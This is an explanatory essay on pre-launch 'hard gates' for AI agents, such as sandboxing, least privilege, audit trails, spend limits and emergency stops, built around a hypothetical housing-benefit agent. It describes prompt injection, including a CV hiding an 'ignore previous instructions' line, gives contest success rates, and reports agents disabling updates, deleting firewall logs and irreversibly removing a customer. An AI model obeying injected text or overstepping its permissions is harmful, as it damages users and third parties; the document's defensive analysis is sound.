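# Minimum no-go requirements for deploying AI agents

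## What AI agents are and why some controls come before launch

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, over several steps. A language model is a program that continues text one fragment (a "token") at a time. A tool is any operation that other software makes available to the model, such as searching a mailbox, running a command or submitting a payment. Unlike an agent, a chatbot answers a question and stops. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, describes an agent's work as a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until the task is done or it needs an answer from a human.

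By the end of 2026, AI agents had become an ordinary consumer product. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September for subscribers paying $100 a month, and on 2 December it opened them to those paying $20, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts its user connects. It can also sign in to websites through a password manager, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists Dots as enabled by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, so a company's staff can be using agents that nobody there decided to launch.

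Official advice is more cautious than the market. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

### How the loop works

The model only produces text, and other software turns some of that text into actions. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the company's documentation for programmers, describes this cycle. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how engineers build these systems, reports an explicit loop of this kind in all mature agents.

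Suppose an employee comes back from a business trip and asks an agent to file the receipts.

1. The software around the model sends it the context, meaning all the text and images the model receives at that step: the builder's instructions, a list of tools, the employee's message and photographs of the receipts.
2. The model produces a request in a fixed format. It names a tool, "submit expense", and fills in the fields: hotel, date, amount.
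3. The software reads the request and runs the operation on the company's expense system.
4. The expense system rejects the hotel bill because it exceeds the nightly cap. The software adds this reply to the context, along with everything that came before.
5. The model processes the longer context and produces its next output, perhaps a question to the employee: may it open the expense policy on the shared drive?

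If the employee agrees, the software fetches the policy and adds its text to the context too. The loop repeats until the model's output contains no tool request.

At the end of step 2, the expense claim is still only a proposal, and the software can block it. Most of the controls that matter at launch work between proposal and execution.

### Where a control can sit

A simple rule for this agent is that it can't submit an expense above $100 until the employee has confirmed it. The easiest place to put this rule is the prompt, the instructions at the top of the context. One sentence there will usually work. But that sentence is only part of the text the model processes, and if the model's output breaks the rule, nothing else stops the claim.

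The surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, can enforce the same rule. A few lines of ordinary code compare the amount with 100 and hold the request until the employee clicks. The comparison works the same way whatever the model has read. The harnesses that Zhou and colleagues describe also cap the number of steps, the cost of each step and the running time. They keep permissions in explicit rules outside the prompt, and an organisation can set some of these rules centrally so that no single project can override them.

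A check of this kind works because "submit expense" has an amount field that code can inspect. Many agents also have a general tool, such as a command line, that lets the model write and run any program. Code in the harness cannot reliably predict what an arbitrary program will do, so the operating system has to limit which files the program can open, which network addresses it can reach, and which account it runs under. Similarly, if the agent's account in the expense system can submit claims but not approve them, nothing the model outputs can change that permission.

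A person can decide instead. The employee may approve each action beforehand or review the results afterwards, or the agent may run alone until a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation, stops it and brings in a person. People can catch problems that the rules don't cover, such as an otherwise valid claim for somebody else's hotel room. But they also tire. Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated permission prompts, and its coding agent now lets them approve a whole plan at the start.

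### Why an agent's errors differ from a chatbot's

A chatbot's wrong answer does harm when somebody believes it and acts on it, but an agent acts on its own mistakes directly. The agent holds real credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof of authority), so a mistaken request looks the same to the receiving system as a proper one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can outpace the people monitoring them and may start secondary tasks or create further agents out of the operator's sight.

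None of this requires an attacker. The same agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates because they cause reboots. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports a more mundane real case from August 2026, in which an assistant booking gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it.

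Attackers make matters worse, because much of what an agent reads comes from strangers. Prompt injection is text in an email, web page or document that an agent wrongly treats as instructions. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A candidate with no access to the system hides a line in their CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the system does so.

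The title of that article, from December 2025, refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers prevent it by sending the visitor's text to the database separately from the commands, so that the database never executes it. Language models have no such separation, because they receive instructions and data as one stream of tokens and predict what comes next from all of it. Developers can lower the success rate of prompt injection by training models to favour the real instructions and by marking outside content as data, but David C thinks it may never go away in the way SQL injection largely has.

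The best public measurements of how easily agents are misled come from a contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026). In it, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to mislead agents through the material the agents processed, across 41 scenarios involving tools, coding and computer use. The contest tested thirteen leading models, and all were vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust, if at all, so buying a more capable one is not in itself a defence. The models date from late 2025, and the figures for current ones will differ. The organisers have repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

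If every attempt were an independent draw at the measured rate, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 140 attempts on the strongest model, where the rate is half a percent, and after about eight on the weakest. Sending 140 emails costs almost nothing. The contestants were probably more skilled than the average sender of junk mail, so the estimate is pessimistic for a small internal agent, but that difference in skill is a poor reason to give any agent unrestricted access to a finance system.

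### Least privilege

If some injections will succeed, it helps to ask before launch what a stranger could do with the agent's tools. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, argues that operators must assume the agent may follow any malicious instruction that reaches the model, and should treat the model's output as untrusted code.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. The receipts agent needs to read the photographs, submit claims in one employee's name and open one policy document. It doesn't need the employee's mailbox or the rest of the shared drive. Designers often grant too much access for convenience. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the examples of a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

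A stricter version, which David C credits to an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's own. Applied literally, this would stop the receipts agent from doing its job. The hotel that wrote the invoice has no right to file claims at the employee's company, so an agent that has just read the invoice could not file one either. Few useful agents could follow the rule fully and still do their jobs. But it does show that the danger arises when an agent has a stranger's text and a powerful tool in the same context, which makes that a sensible point to require the employee's confirmation.

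### Preventing, detecting and recovering

Limits on access prevent harm, while other controls only detect it or help to repair it afterwards. These kinds of control are easy to confuse. For example, a log of every claim the receipts agent files doesn't stop the agent from filing bad ones. Someone reading the log may notice that the agent has claimed for the same dinner six times, but the company still needs a way to withdraw the claims and cut off the agent's account.

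Detection has to check the outcome of an agent's work as well as the transcript. Anthropic's guidance on testing agents distinguishes the two: a flight-booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Attackers usually need several tries to get an injection right, so a run of rejected tool calls may be the first visible sign of one. Recovery is more limited, because an operator can restore an earlier version of a file or of the agent itself but cannot retrieve a confidential document once the agent has emailed it to a stranger.

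Some controls have to be in place before an agent takes its first live action. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks and credentials a running program can reach. It is of little use if it is set up after the program has copied a password. Logging also has to start before launch, because no one can go back and record what an agent did last week.

Even a small, closely watched pilot needs some controls before it starts. Without enforced limits on access, a record of what happened and a way to stop the agent, the first phase carries much the same risk as the last. Deployers can still add other controls as problems appear. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend phased deployment, expanding an agent's access and autonomy as deployers gain experience with it, and some things, such as how often the agent should ask for approval, are hard to settle any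 other way.

### Who can install which control

The developer trains the model. The builder turns it into an agent by writing the prompt and the harness and choosing the tools. The deployer puts the agent to use. One organisation may fill more than one of these roles.

| Role | What it has in its hands | Controls it can install |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Training, and the service that runs the model | Training against injected instructions; monitoring of traffic for attacks; isolation of any tools it runs on its own servers |
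| Builder of the agent | Prompt, harness, choice of tools | Checks on each request; approval steps; limits on steps and cost; logging |
| Deployer | Accounts, data, network, staff | Narrow credentials; network restrictions; budgets; human reviewers; withdrawal of access |

OpenAI is both the developer and the builder of Dots. Its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate computer for each Dot and a separate check before the Dot acts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the company's payment feature lets agents pay without access to the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase. A customer could hardly add these controls from outside, but only the customer can decide whether to connect the payroll mailbox.

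The division also depends on where each tool runs, which customers may overlook. The customer's own software runs most Claude tools, so it can inspect each request first. Web search and code execution can instead run on Anthropic's servers, where the operation has normally finished before the customer's software receives any record of it. A customer that wants a person to approve each web request would have to run the web search tool itself.

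A deployer that buys a finished agent cannot build every control, but it can check whether each one exists, test it, and decline to launch the agent without it.

### The candidate gates

Six controls are candidates for a hard gate, a requirement that blocks deployment if unmet, whatever the agent's other merits:

- isolation of code, so that programs nobody has reviewed run inside a sandbox;
- limited access, which applies least privilege to the agent's accounts, data and tools;
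- a human decision, where the outcome seriously affects an individual, such as a refusal of credit or work;
- an audit trail, sufficient to reconstruct what the agent did, on whose authority and with what result;
- a spend limit, an enforced ceiling on what the agent can cost in computing or pay out;
- an emergency stop, a tested way to halt the agent from outside and withdraw its access.

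## How a hard gate differs from a risk-tolerance judgement

A deployer can use a scoring rule or a gate rule to decide whether to launch an agent that has most of the controls on its list. Under a scoring rule, reviewers mark each control, average the marks and launch the agent if the average reaches a threshold, so strengths offset weaknesses. Under a gate rule, the agent has to meet every gate before anyone weighs its merits. The two rules lead to the same decision for many agents, but they differ when an agent is good in general and lacks one control entirely.

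### What an average hides

Suppose a company scores each of five controls out of 100 and launches any agent that averages at least 75. A coding agent scores 95 each for limited access, audit trail, spend limit and emergency stop, but 0 for isolation because nobody has built it a sandbox. Its average is 76, so the company launches it, and the agent can run unreviewed programs on a machine that holds the company's passwords.

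Averaging the scores for different controls assumes that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Sometimes it can. A small spend limit makes up for slow monitoring, because less money can go missing before somebody notices. But even an excellent audit trail doesn't stop a program from copying a password, because it only records what the program does.

Giving isolation more weight only partly solves the problem. If it counts for 22% of the total and the other four controls share the rest, the coding agent scores 74.1 and fails, but an agent with a zero for isolation and perfect marks elsewhere would still score 78 and pass. At a threshold of 75, a zero on one control guarantees failure only if that control's weight is above 25%. Since the weights add up to 100%, at most three controls can have that much weight.

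A company that wants a zero on any one of six controls to block launch has to weight the controls about equally and raise the threshold for the average score above 83.3. If it picks 84, an agent that scores 80 out of 100 on every control can't launch, but an agent with five perfect scores and a 10 for a nearly useless sandbox averages 85 and can. A gate rule avoids this by taking the control out of the average. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for grading agents, adds gates to its score for the same reason.

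Companies that develop new products have long used both rules together. In Robert Cooper's "stage-gate" method, senior managers decide after each stage of a project whether to keep funding it. Bortoluzzi's *Management of Innovation*, a set of course slides from the University of Trieste, reproduces a description of the criteria. Managers reject any project that fails a "Must Meet" question. They rate the others on "Should Meet" items, which are desirable features, and add up the ratings.

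The same slides show an example scorecard on which eight evaluators mark a project called Monty-21 out of 10 on six criteria. Four of them gave it 0 for reward against risk. The project still averaged 34.4 points out of 60, or 57%, and the decision was to go ahead. Averaging across evaluators reduced the effect of the zeros, and adding up the criteria reduced it further.

That may well have been a good decision. Cooper (2006) reports in *Winning at new products* that only one product concept in seven becomes a winner, so a company that cancelled every project whose reward was in doubt would develop very little. Scoring suits this kind of gamble because, if Monty-21 flops, the company loses money that it knowingly put at risk, and its other products can make up the loss.

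### Where the weighing starts

A risk-tolerance judgement is a decision about how much remaining risk to accept in return for a benefit. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), makes such judgements and sets firm limits within one framework, which it first developed for nuclear power stations. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sorts risks into three regions:

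- An unacceptable risk is one that HSE rules out whatever the benefits, unless the operator can reduce it or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. For workers, HSE puts the boundary at about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year.
- A tolerable risk is one that people will live with for the sake of a benefit, such as jobs or electricity. The operator has to assess it properly, keep it as low as reasonably practicable and review it periodically.
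- A broadly acceptable risk is about as small as the ones people ignore in daily life. HSE's guideline here is a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death a year.

A hard gate works like the boundary of the unacceptable region, and risk-tolerance judgements belong below it.

HSE chose this mixture because each simpler criterion has a flaw when regulators use it alone. If everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, regulators tend to plan for unrealistic worst cases. Comparing costs with benefits avoids that but doesn't limit the risk that one person may have to carry. Requiring the best available technology everywhere would force furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory. In 2025 HSE was moving the framework onto webpages and did not intend to change its principles.

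HSE acknowledges that its numerical limits rarely constrain operators, since most British industries do much better. Established good practice has more effect day to day. HSE expects operators to adopt it "irrespective of specific risk estimates", and gives the example of a guard over a machine's moving parts. If good practice requires a guard, the machine must have one however briefly it runs. A deployer who wants to skip the sandbox because a pilot lasts only two weeks is making the same argument from short duration that HSE rejects.

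Nobody can insist on good practice before it exists, so for hazards that are new or not well studied, HSE relies instead on assessing the risk and comparing the options. Some hazards of AI agents are already familiar. People were running untrusted programs in isolation long before language models, and a deployer can use what they learned. There is no comparable history for deciding how often a person should approve an agent's actions.

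The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology does not prescribe a risk tolerance. It does advise developers and deployers to stop safely when a system presents unacceptable risks, for example when severe harm is already occurring. But a company that adopts the framework still has to choose its own gates.

### Reasons for making a control a gate

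A requirement is usually made a hard gate because the harm would be severe or irreversible. Irreversibility alone is a weak test, because every email an agent sends is irreversible and most of them don't matter. Severity is a better test, but with enough imagination you can connect almost any agent to a catastrophe. HSE deals with a similar problem by asking operators to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm.

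Expected loss is a less reliable guide when losses are severe. It averages over many years or many companies, and a firm that goes bankrupt after the first incident never reaches the good years. Severity is a reason to require controls that prevent the harm or cut it short, but the reason to require an audit trail is that logging has to start before launch.

The next reason applies where there is an attacker, because past rates predict attacks less reliably than they predict steadier risks. HSE reports that the use of gas killed about one person in 1,510,000 a year in Great Britain between 1994 and 1999, and a forecaster could reasonably have expected a similar rate the year after. But an attacker may ignore an agent for eleven months and then send it a thousand emails on the afternoon it gets access to the payment system.

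Contest results don't remove this uncertainty because they only give a success rate per attempt, such as the half a percent that He and Zharmagambetov report for the most robust model. The yearly risk also depends on how many attempts the attacker chooses to make.

Still, a company that blocked every launch involving a risk of unknown probability would never launch anything. HSE says that a lack of certainty is no reason to delay preventive action, but that the action should be proportionate to the risk. An unknown probability is a good reason for a gate if the control is cheap, but not if it costs more than the agent is worth.

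Another reason is that the harm may fall on people who never accepted the risk. For members of the public exposed to an imposed risk, HSE sets the upper limit at 1 in 10,000 a year, a tenth of the limit for workers. An average can also hide who bears the risk. The average risk from gas was low enough to count as broadly acceptable, yet HSE took enforcement action because some landlords were skipping a simple safety check to save money, which put their tenants in danger. Similarly, a company that uses an agent to screen job applicants keeps the savings, but its accounts don't include the harm to applicants who are wrongly rejected.

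This reason doesn't cover every case either. If a sandbox protects only the deployer's own machines, the deployer is entitled to risk them, so making the sandbox a hard gate needs a different justification.

Finally, a reviewer must be able to check compliance with a yes or a no. The rule "No refusal goes out until a named person has decided the case" can be checked this way. A requirement for "appropriate human oversight" is a risk-tolerance judgement, because two honest reviewers can disagree about what is appropriate. Companies may also gate whatever is easy to check. For example, a reviewer can easily confirm that a policy document exists, but its existence shows almost nothing about what the agent can do.

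These reasons don't carry equal weight. A clear check is essential, because without one people will argue over the requirement at every launch. If there is a clear check, a foreseeable severe harm and a control that adds little burden are enough to justify a gate. Serious harm to outsiders can justify one even when the control is burdensome. A target such as "98% of answers correct" would make a bad gate even though a test can measure it. Each further point of accuracy takes more work than the last, many of the remaining errors may be trivial, and the accuracy an agent needs depends on what it is for.

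### The break-even sum

Dividing a control's yearly cost by the loss it would prevent gives the yearly chance of that loss above which the control pays for itself. If isolation costs $5,000 a year and prevents a loss of $1 million, that threshold is 5,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.5%. The deployer only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 0.5%, which doesn't require a precise estimate.

| Loss that isolation would prevent | Yearly chance above which $5,000 a year pays |
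|---|---|
| $20,000 | 25% |
| $100,000 | 5% |
| $1 million | 0.5% |
| $10 million | 0.05% |

The contest gives a rough sense of scale. Suppose half a percent of injection attempts succeed and one success in fifty leads to the million-dollar loss. Each attempt then has a 0.01% chance of causing the loss, and fifty attempts a year bring the annual chance to about 0.5%. An agent that reads email from strangers could easily receive that many.

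Two corrections raise the break-even chance. No sandbox is perfect, and one that prevents 80% of such losses breaks even at 0.625%. Delay also costs money. If the agent saves $10,000 a week and the sandbox takes four weeks to build, the total first-year cost is $45,000 and the break-even chance is 4.5%. Teams that object to a gate are often objecting, reasonably, to the delay. A company can avoid most of that delay by keeping a standard sandbox ready for all its agents.

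British safety law, by contrast, deliberately favours safety when weighing risk against cost. HSE's guidance on what "reasonably practicable" means cites Edwards v. The National Coal Board, a Court of Appeal case about whether a mine's owner should have made the roof and sides of a road secure. The court held that the risk has to be weighed against the measures needed to eliminate it. Under HSE's guidance, an operator may refuse a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If a deployer takes that to mean three times the benefit, the break-even chance in the original example falls from 0.5% to about 0.17%.

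Although the sum is easy, redoing it for each agent is unreliable, because nobody can tell a 0.4% chance from a 0.6% chance and the people doing the estimate usually want to launch. In the case of isolation, slight, sincere optimism would be enough to decide the outcome. Cooper describes a similar weakness in financial forecasts for new products. He argues that the forecasting tools are sound, but that estimates of sales, cost and time are least reliable early in a project, when managers make the key decisions.

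A hard gate can also save time when a company has many agents to assess. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), an economic analysis of law, compares rules, whose content lawmakers fix beforehand, with standards, whose content a judge supplies after the event. Rules usually take more work to create but less to interpret and apply each time. Suppose a company needs 40 hours to agree on a gate and one hour to check each agent against it, while a fresh assessment takes nine hours per agent. Both approaches take 45 hours for five agents, and the gate takes less time for six or more. A company that will only run one unusual agent might do better to assess it individually.

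Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out how it applies to them. An engineer who knows from the start that code has to run in a sandbox will design for one, but if all they know is that a committee will consider the risks in March, they will probably wait until then.

### Do absolute rules ignore context?

Any rule fixed in advance will stop some harmless agents and let through some harmful ones. A coding agent that works on public data, on a spare laptop with no passwords or network connection, hardly needs another layer of isolation, and critics of gates can cite many similar cases.

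Aviation has met the same objection without giving up its rules. In the United States, an aircraft with broken equipment may not take off by default. The exceptions are in a document called the minimum equipment list, and the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) explains how airlines and other operators use it. Despite its name, the list contains the items that may be out of order. Any unlisted item that affects airworthiness, such as the wings, has to work.

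The conditions attached to each item account for context. An aircraft that is staying out of icing conditions doesn't need working de-icing equipment, and one that won't fly at night may be able to go without a landing light. For AI agents, these conditions are called triggers, the facts that make a gate apply. The laptop agent can be exempt in the same way if the company writes down in advance that a machine with no network, no credentials and nothing worth stealing already counts as a sandbox.

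The exceptions have limits. Repairs have deadlines, and the FAA is clear that the list does not allow an operator to fly with broken equipment indefinitely. An operator works from a master list for its type of aircraft, and its own list may be stricter but never more lenient. Under the regulation *Inoperative instruments and equipment*, in the US government's online code of regulations (the eCFR), the list can't include equipment that is essential for safe operation under all conditions. An operator can still apply for a special flight permit. For an agent, a waiver could serve the same purpose by giving recorded, time-limited permission to deploy with a gate unmet.

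For gliders and some other light aircraft, the regulation lets a pilot fly with a broken item and no approved list, but two gates come before any judgement of risk. The item must not be one that the rules require for that aircraft and kind of flight, and someone must remove it, or switch it off and label it "Inoperative". A qualified pilot or mechanic then judges whether flying without it is a hazard. If the broken item is a required one, that judgement can't clear the aircraft to fly.

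The aviation rule that "everything not listed must work" relies on an aircraft's approved design to specify what "everything" is. An AI agent has no such design on file, and its tools may change every week. A deployer can copy the written conditions and the deadlines, but it will have to list what is required instead of what may be missing, and that list will omit any requirement its writers didn't think of.

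### Do gates imply unlimited value?

Economists make the complaint more sharply. If no benefit can outweigh a missing control, the control is apparently worth any amount of money, but nobody behaves as if it were.

A company can weigh costs and benefits once for a whole class of agents, without repeating the exercise for each one. Even an outright ban can rest on such a comparison. Britain prohibits the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that is very hard to contain. HSE's document justifies keeping the ban on the ground that alternatives are in accepted use, so the effort of controlling the substance would be disproportionate.

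A gate also never requires unlimited spending, because the deployer can pay for the control, launch the agent without the feature that triggers the gate, or not launch it. For example, an agent that drafts code for a person to read and run is less convenient than one that runs the code itself, but it needs no sandbox of its own.

Not launching an agent can also cause harm, sometimes to people outside the company. An agent that spots dangerous errors in prescriptions helps no one while it waits for approval. HSE allows for a similar case, in which emergency crews may have to enter the intolerable region briefly to save lives. The objection is partly right, because a company with no way to make exceptions will eventually cause harm by following its own rule.

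### When gates become ritual

People who have worked under gates complain more about the paperwork than about the theory. Bortoluzzi's slides quote a summary of criticisms of stage-gate systems, including that they are too rigid, too bureaucratic and full of checklists that add no value. According to the same passage, some authors blame faulty implementation, and later versions have corrected some of the deficiencies. Cooper, who invented the method, had declared the "rigid, lock-stepped process" dead by 2006. Blaming implementation is a convenient defence for an inventor, but Cooper does give a usable sign that gates are working properly, which is that they kill mediocre projects, as they do at the companies with the best results.

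The number of gates also matters. Suppose each gate wrongly blocks one sound agent in twenty, because a test is flaky or a form is missing, and these errors are independent. Six gates will then block about 26% of sound agents, and thirty gates about 79%. No organisation will tolerate blocking 79% for long. Reviewers will start approving agents without proper checks, or teams will relabel their agents to avoid review. Both habits weaken all thirty gates, including the six that mattered.

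Lists of gates grow easily, because every incident prompts a new item and nobody gets credit for deleting one. A deployer can keep the list short by checking what each gate last stopped. A gate that has never blocked a launch might be useless, or engineers might be designing systems that always meet it. A reviewer can find out with little effort by deliberately breaking the control and checking whether the gate blocks the launch.

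### The judgement inside each gate

Even a good gate contains a risk-tolerance judgement. For example, one gate is that an agent that can spend money may not go live without an enforced spend limit. Whether that limit should be $50 or $5,000 a day is a judgement that depends on what the agent buys and what the company can afford to lose. All six candidate gates combine a fixed requirement with a judgement of this kind.

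| Control | What the gate requires | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of code | Unreviewed programs run only in a sandbox | Which network addresses they may reach |
| Limited access | The agent has its own restricted account | Which folders and systems the task justifies |
| Human decision | A person decides before a refusal takes effect | How much time each case deserves |
| Audit trail | Recording starts before the first live action | How much detail to keep, and for how long |
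| Spend limit | Software outside the model enforces a ceiling | The amount |
| Emergency stop | Somebody has tested it on this agent | How many seconds it may take |

British rules on hazardous substances, as HSE described them in 2001, worked in the same way. For some of the most dangerous substances, the regulator set a maximum exposure limit that no employer could exceed. It set this at the level reasonably practicable for the kind of work where control was hardest, so it was generous for everyone else. Employers therefore also had to reduce exposure as far below the limit as was reasonably practicable. A company-wide spending limit for agents has the same weakness. If one purchasing agent needs to spend $5,000 a day, a common limit of $5,000 is far too high for an agent that files receipts, which should have its own lower limit.

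The judgement can also make the gate useless. A ceiling of $10 million a day passes the yes-or-no check but protects nobody, so the team that wants to launch shouldn't be the only one to choose the number. Whoever chooses it should write down the loss they are prepared to accept.

The best time to set a strict numerical limit is before launch. When HSE advises on new housing near a chemical plant, it recommends refusal if a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, which is ten times stricter than its general limit for the public. It can be this strict because refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs much less than making an existing estate safe. Lowering an agent's spend limit is similarly easy before launch. It is harder six months later, when three departments depend on the agent and each has a reason to oppose the change.

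## Choosing the gates that apply to a given agent

Not every agent needs all six gates. An agent that can't run code doesn't need a sandbox, and an agent that only reorders printer paper makes no decisions about people. A deployer lists what the agent can do and what it can affect, then checks the list for anything that triggers a gate.

In a hypothetical example, a city plans to launch an agent that handles housing benefit applications. The agent reads applicants' emails and uploaded documents, then writes and runs code to reconcile their declared incomes with those in the documents. It pays arrears of up to $300 itself and recommends granting or refusing benefit in 400 cases a day.

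### Listing what the agent can do

*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a proposal from three IBM employees for governing agents, starts with an inventory of every tool and data source the agent can reach at each stage of its loop, based on the code, configuration and documentation. Each capability then goes into a risk register beside the harm it could cause. In the paper's example, a hospital's diagnostic agent can open patient records, so the register includes the risk that a summary leaks a patient's identity. The agent also runs code to check drug interactions, which adds the risk that malicious input makes a dangerous combination look safe.

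Six headings are enough to find the triggers.

| What to list | Details to record | The housing-benefit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Every operation the agent can request, including general ones such as a command line | Read email, open uploads, run code, pay arrears, file a recommendation |
| Data | What it can read or change, and how sensitive that is | Incomes, rents and bank details |
| Inputs | Everyone whose text can reach the model | Anyone who emails the benefits office or uploads a file |
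| Credentials | Each account and key, with everything it permits | Accounts for the mailbox, the case system and the payment system |
| Effects | What changes outside the agent, and whether staff can reverse it | Payments, and recommendations in applicants' files |
| People affected | Who bears the cost of a mistake | Applicants and their households |

Credentials are easy to get wrong in the inventory, because people tend to write down what they intend the agent to do rather than what its account allows. Naik and colleagues give the example of a reporting agent that only needs to read a database but logs in with an account that can also delete tables. The inventory for that agent has to include the permission to delete tables.

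Requests from employees count as inputs too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs security patches and can write almost anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, although the insider isn't in the IT group allowed to delete them.

Putting numbers beside the entries also helps. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which publishes the AIUC-1 certification standard for agents, suggests several in its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board. They include the largest transaction the agent can make, how fast it can make them, how many records it can open and how long staff would need to detect and reverse an error. The housing-benefit agent would pay out $120,000 in a day if it made one maximum payment of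 $300 in each of its 400 cases, and that total is more useful to a reviewer than "up to $300".

Two agents with the same tools can carry different risks. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) separates an agent's "action-space" (the actions its tools and permissions allow) from its autonomy (the degree to which it decides for itself how to reach a goal). IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes four degrees of human involvement. A person may approve every action, only significant steps, or only critical steps and failures, or may just observe.

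The housing-benefit agent doesn't fit any one of these because it pays arrears on its own but only recommends a refusal. The city should therefore record the degree of involvement for each effect rather than for the agent as a whole.

Tools are hardest to list for agents that mainly use a computer with a browser. As IMDA points out, such an agent can do anything a person could do by clicking and typing, so the entry "uses a browser" covers all its tools but gives a reviewer almost no information. It is more useful to list the accounts the browser can sign in to and the sites it can reach.

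### From the list to the triggers

Naik and colleagues require isolation only for agents that run code. Each of the other five gates can have a similar trigger, a condition without which the control would be of little use.

| Trigger | Gate | When the gate does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can run code or commands that nobody has reviewed | Isolation of code | It only calls fixed, reviewed tools, or it drafts code for a person to review and run |
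| It holds a credential or can reach data that isn't public | Limited access | It reads only public information and has no account anywhere |
| Its output decides, or recommends, something with a serious effect on an individual | Human decision | The outcome concerns no individual, or the effect is trivial, such as the order of a reading list |
| It can change something outside itself, or contributes to a decision about a person | Audit trail | It works on invented data with no connection to live systems |
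| It uses computing that costs money by the amount used, or it can pay | Spend limit | It runs on hardware the deployer has already paid for, and none of its tools costs money |
| It can take a further step without a person's approval | Emergency stop | It proposes one action at a time and a person carries it out |

Nearly every useful agent needs limited access, an audit trail and a spend limit, because it uses an account, takes actions that have effects and costs money to run. Agents differ more in whether they run code and whether they affect decisions about people.

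The housing-benefit agent triggers all six gates:

- It writes new code for each case and runs it, so it needs a sandbox.
- It has accounts in three city systems and reads household finances, so it needs limited access.
- A refusal can cost someone their home, so a person has to decide.
- Its payments and recommendations change people's files and finances, so it needs an audit trail.
- It pays out money and uses a model that charges by the token, so it needs a spend limit.
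- It works through hundreds of cases without anyone approving each step, so it needs an emergency stop.

The trigger includes recommendations because an official who accepts every recommendation unread has left the decision to the agent. It therefore covers the city's agent even if the agent only recommends refusals and officials decide them.

Khan and colleagues' example register lists one risk beside each capability. This format makes it easy to miss combinations of a stranger's text and a powerful tool, such as an applicant's payslip and the power to pay $300. A reviewer can find these combinations by checking, for each effect the agent can have, whether a stranger's text can reach the model beforehand.

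A planned revision of AgentStripes, the grading scheme by Naik and colleagues, covers this combination. Labelling outside text as data will no longer be enough to pass. Once an agent has read such text, its consequential actions will need approval or will have to stay within a list fixed beforehand. This requirement fits best under the limited access gate.

A deployer can also redesign the agent to remove a trigger. If the rules for counting income are fixed, the city's programmers could write one calculator, review it and give it to the agent as a tool, and the agent would no longer need a sandbox. But the calculator will fail on payslips in unexpected formats, and staff will have to handle those. LatticeFlow, a company that has broken IMDA's framework down into separate controls, includes a similar check before any development starts, because fixed workflows suit some tasks better than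 agents do.

Sometimes a reviewer can't tell whether a trigger is present, for instance because a vendor won't disclose whether its product runs code. It is safer to assume the product does run code until the vendor shows otherwise.

When a gate's trigger is absent, the reviewer should record the gate as "not applicable", not "passed". Otherwise, if someone adds a payment tool six months later, the gate will apply but the file will already show a pass. The rules Naik and colleagues applied in their study gave an agent an adequate rating for controlling consequential actions even if it could not take any, and their revision corrects this.

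### What published lists require

The guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners contains two sets of prerequisites that only partly overlap. In the conclusion, the agencies call strong governance, explicit accountability, rigorous monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites". An appendix lists security prerequisites for the design and development of agents. These include strong authentication, a sandboxed environment, rate limits, least privilege, credentials that expire when the job is done, and a tested incident response plan. Human approval isn't among them, although the agencies elsewhere advise deployers to prevent agents from taking high-impact actions without it.

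Few of these items would work as gates as worded. A reviewer can't answer yes or no to "rigorous monitoring", and the agencies describe the appendix as prerequisites "to consider". But they also say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval, and that advice translates directly into a rule.

If the city followed the agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, it could not deploy the housing-benefit agent, however good the agent's controls were. Stanford's *Know Your Risks*, a set of rules for AI systems at the university, instead puts decisions about financial aid in a high-risk tier with heavier oversight.

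Staff at Stanford have to classify every AI system before deployment, in two ways. One is by risk:

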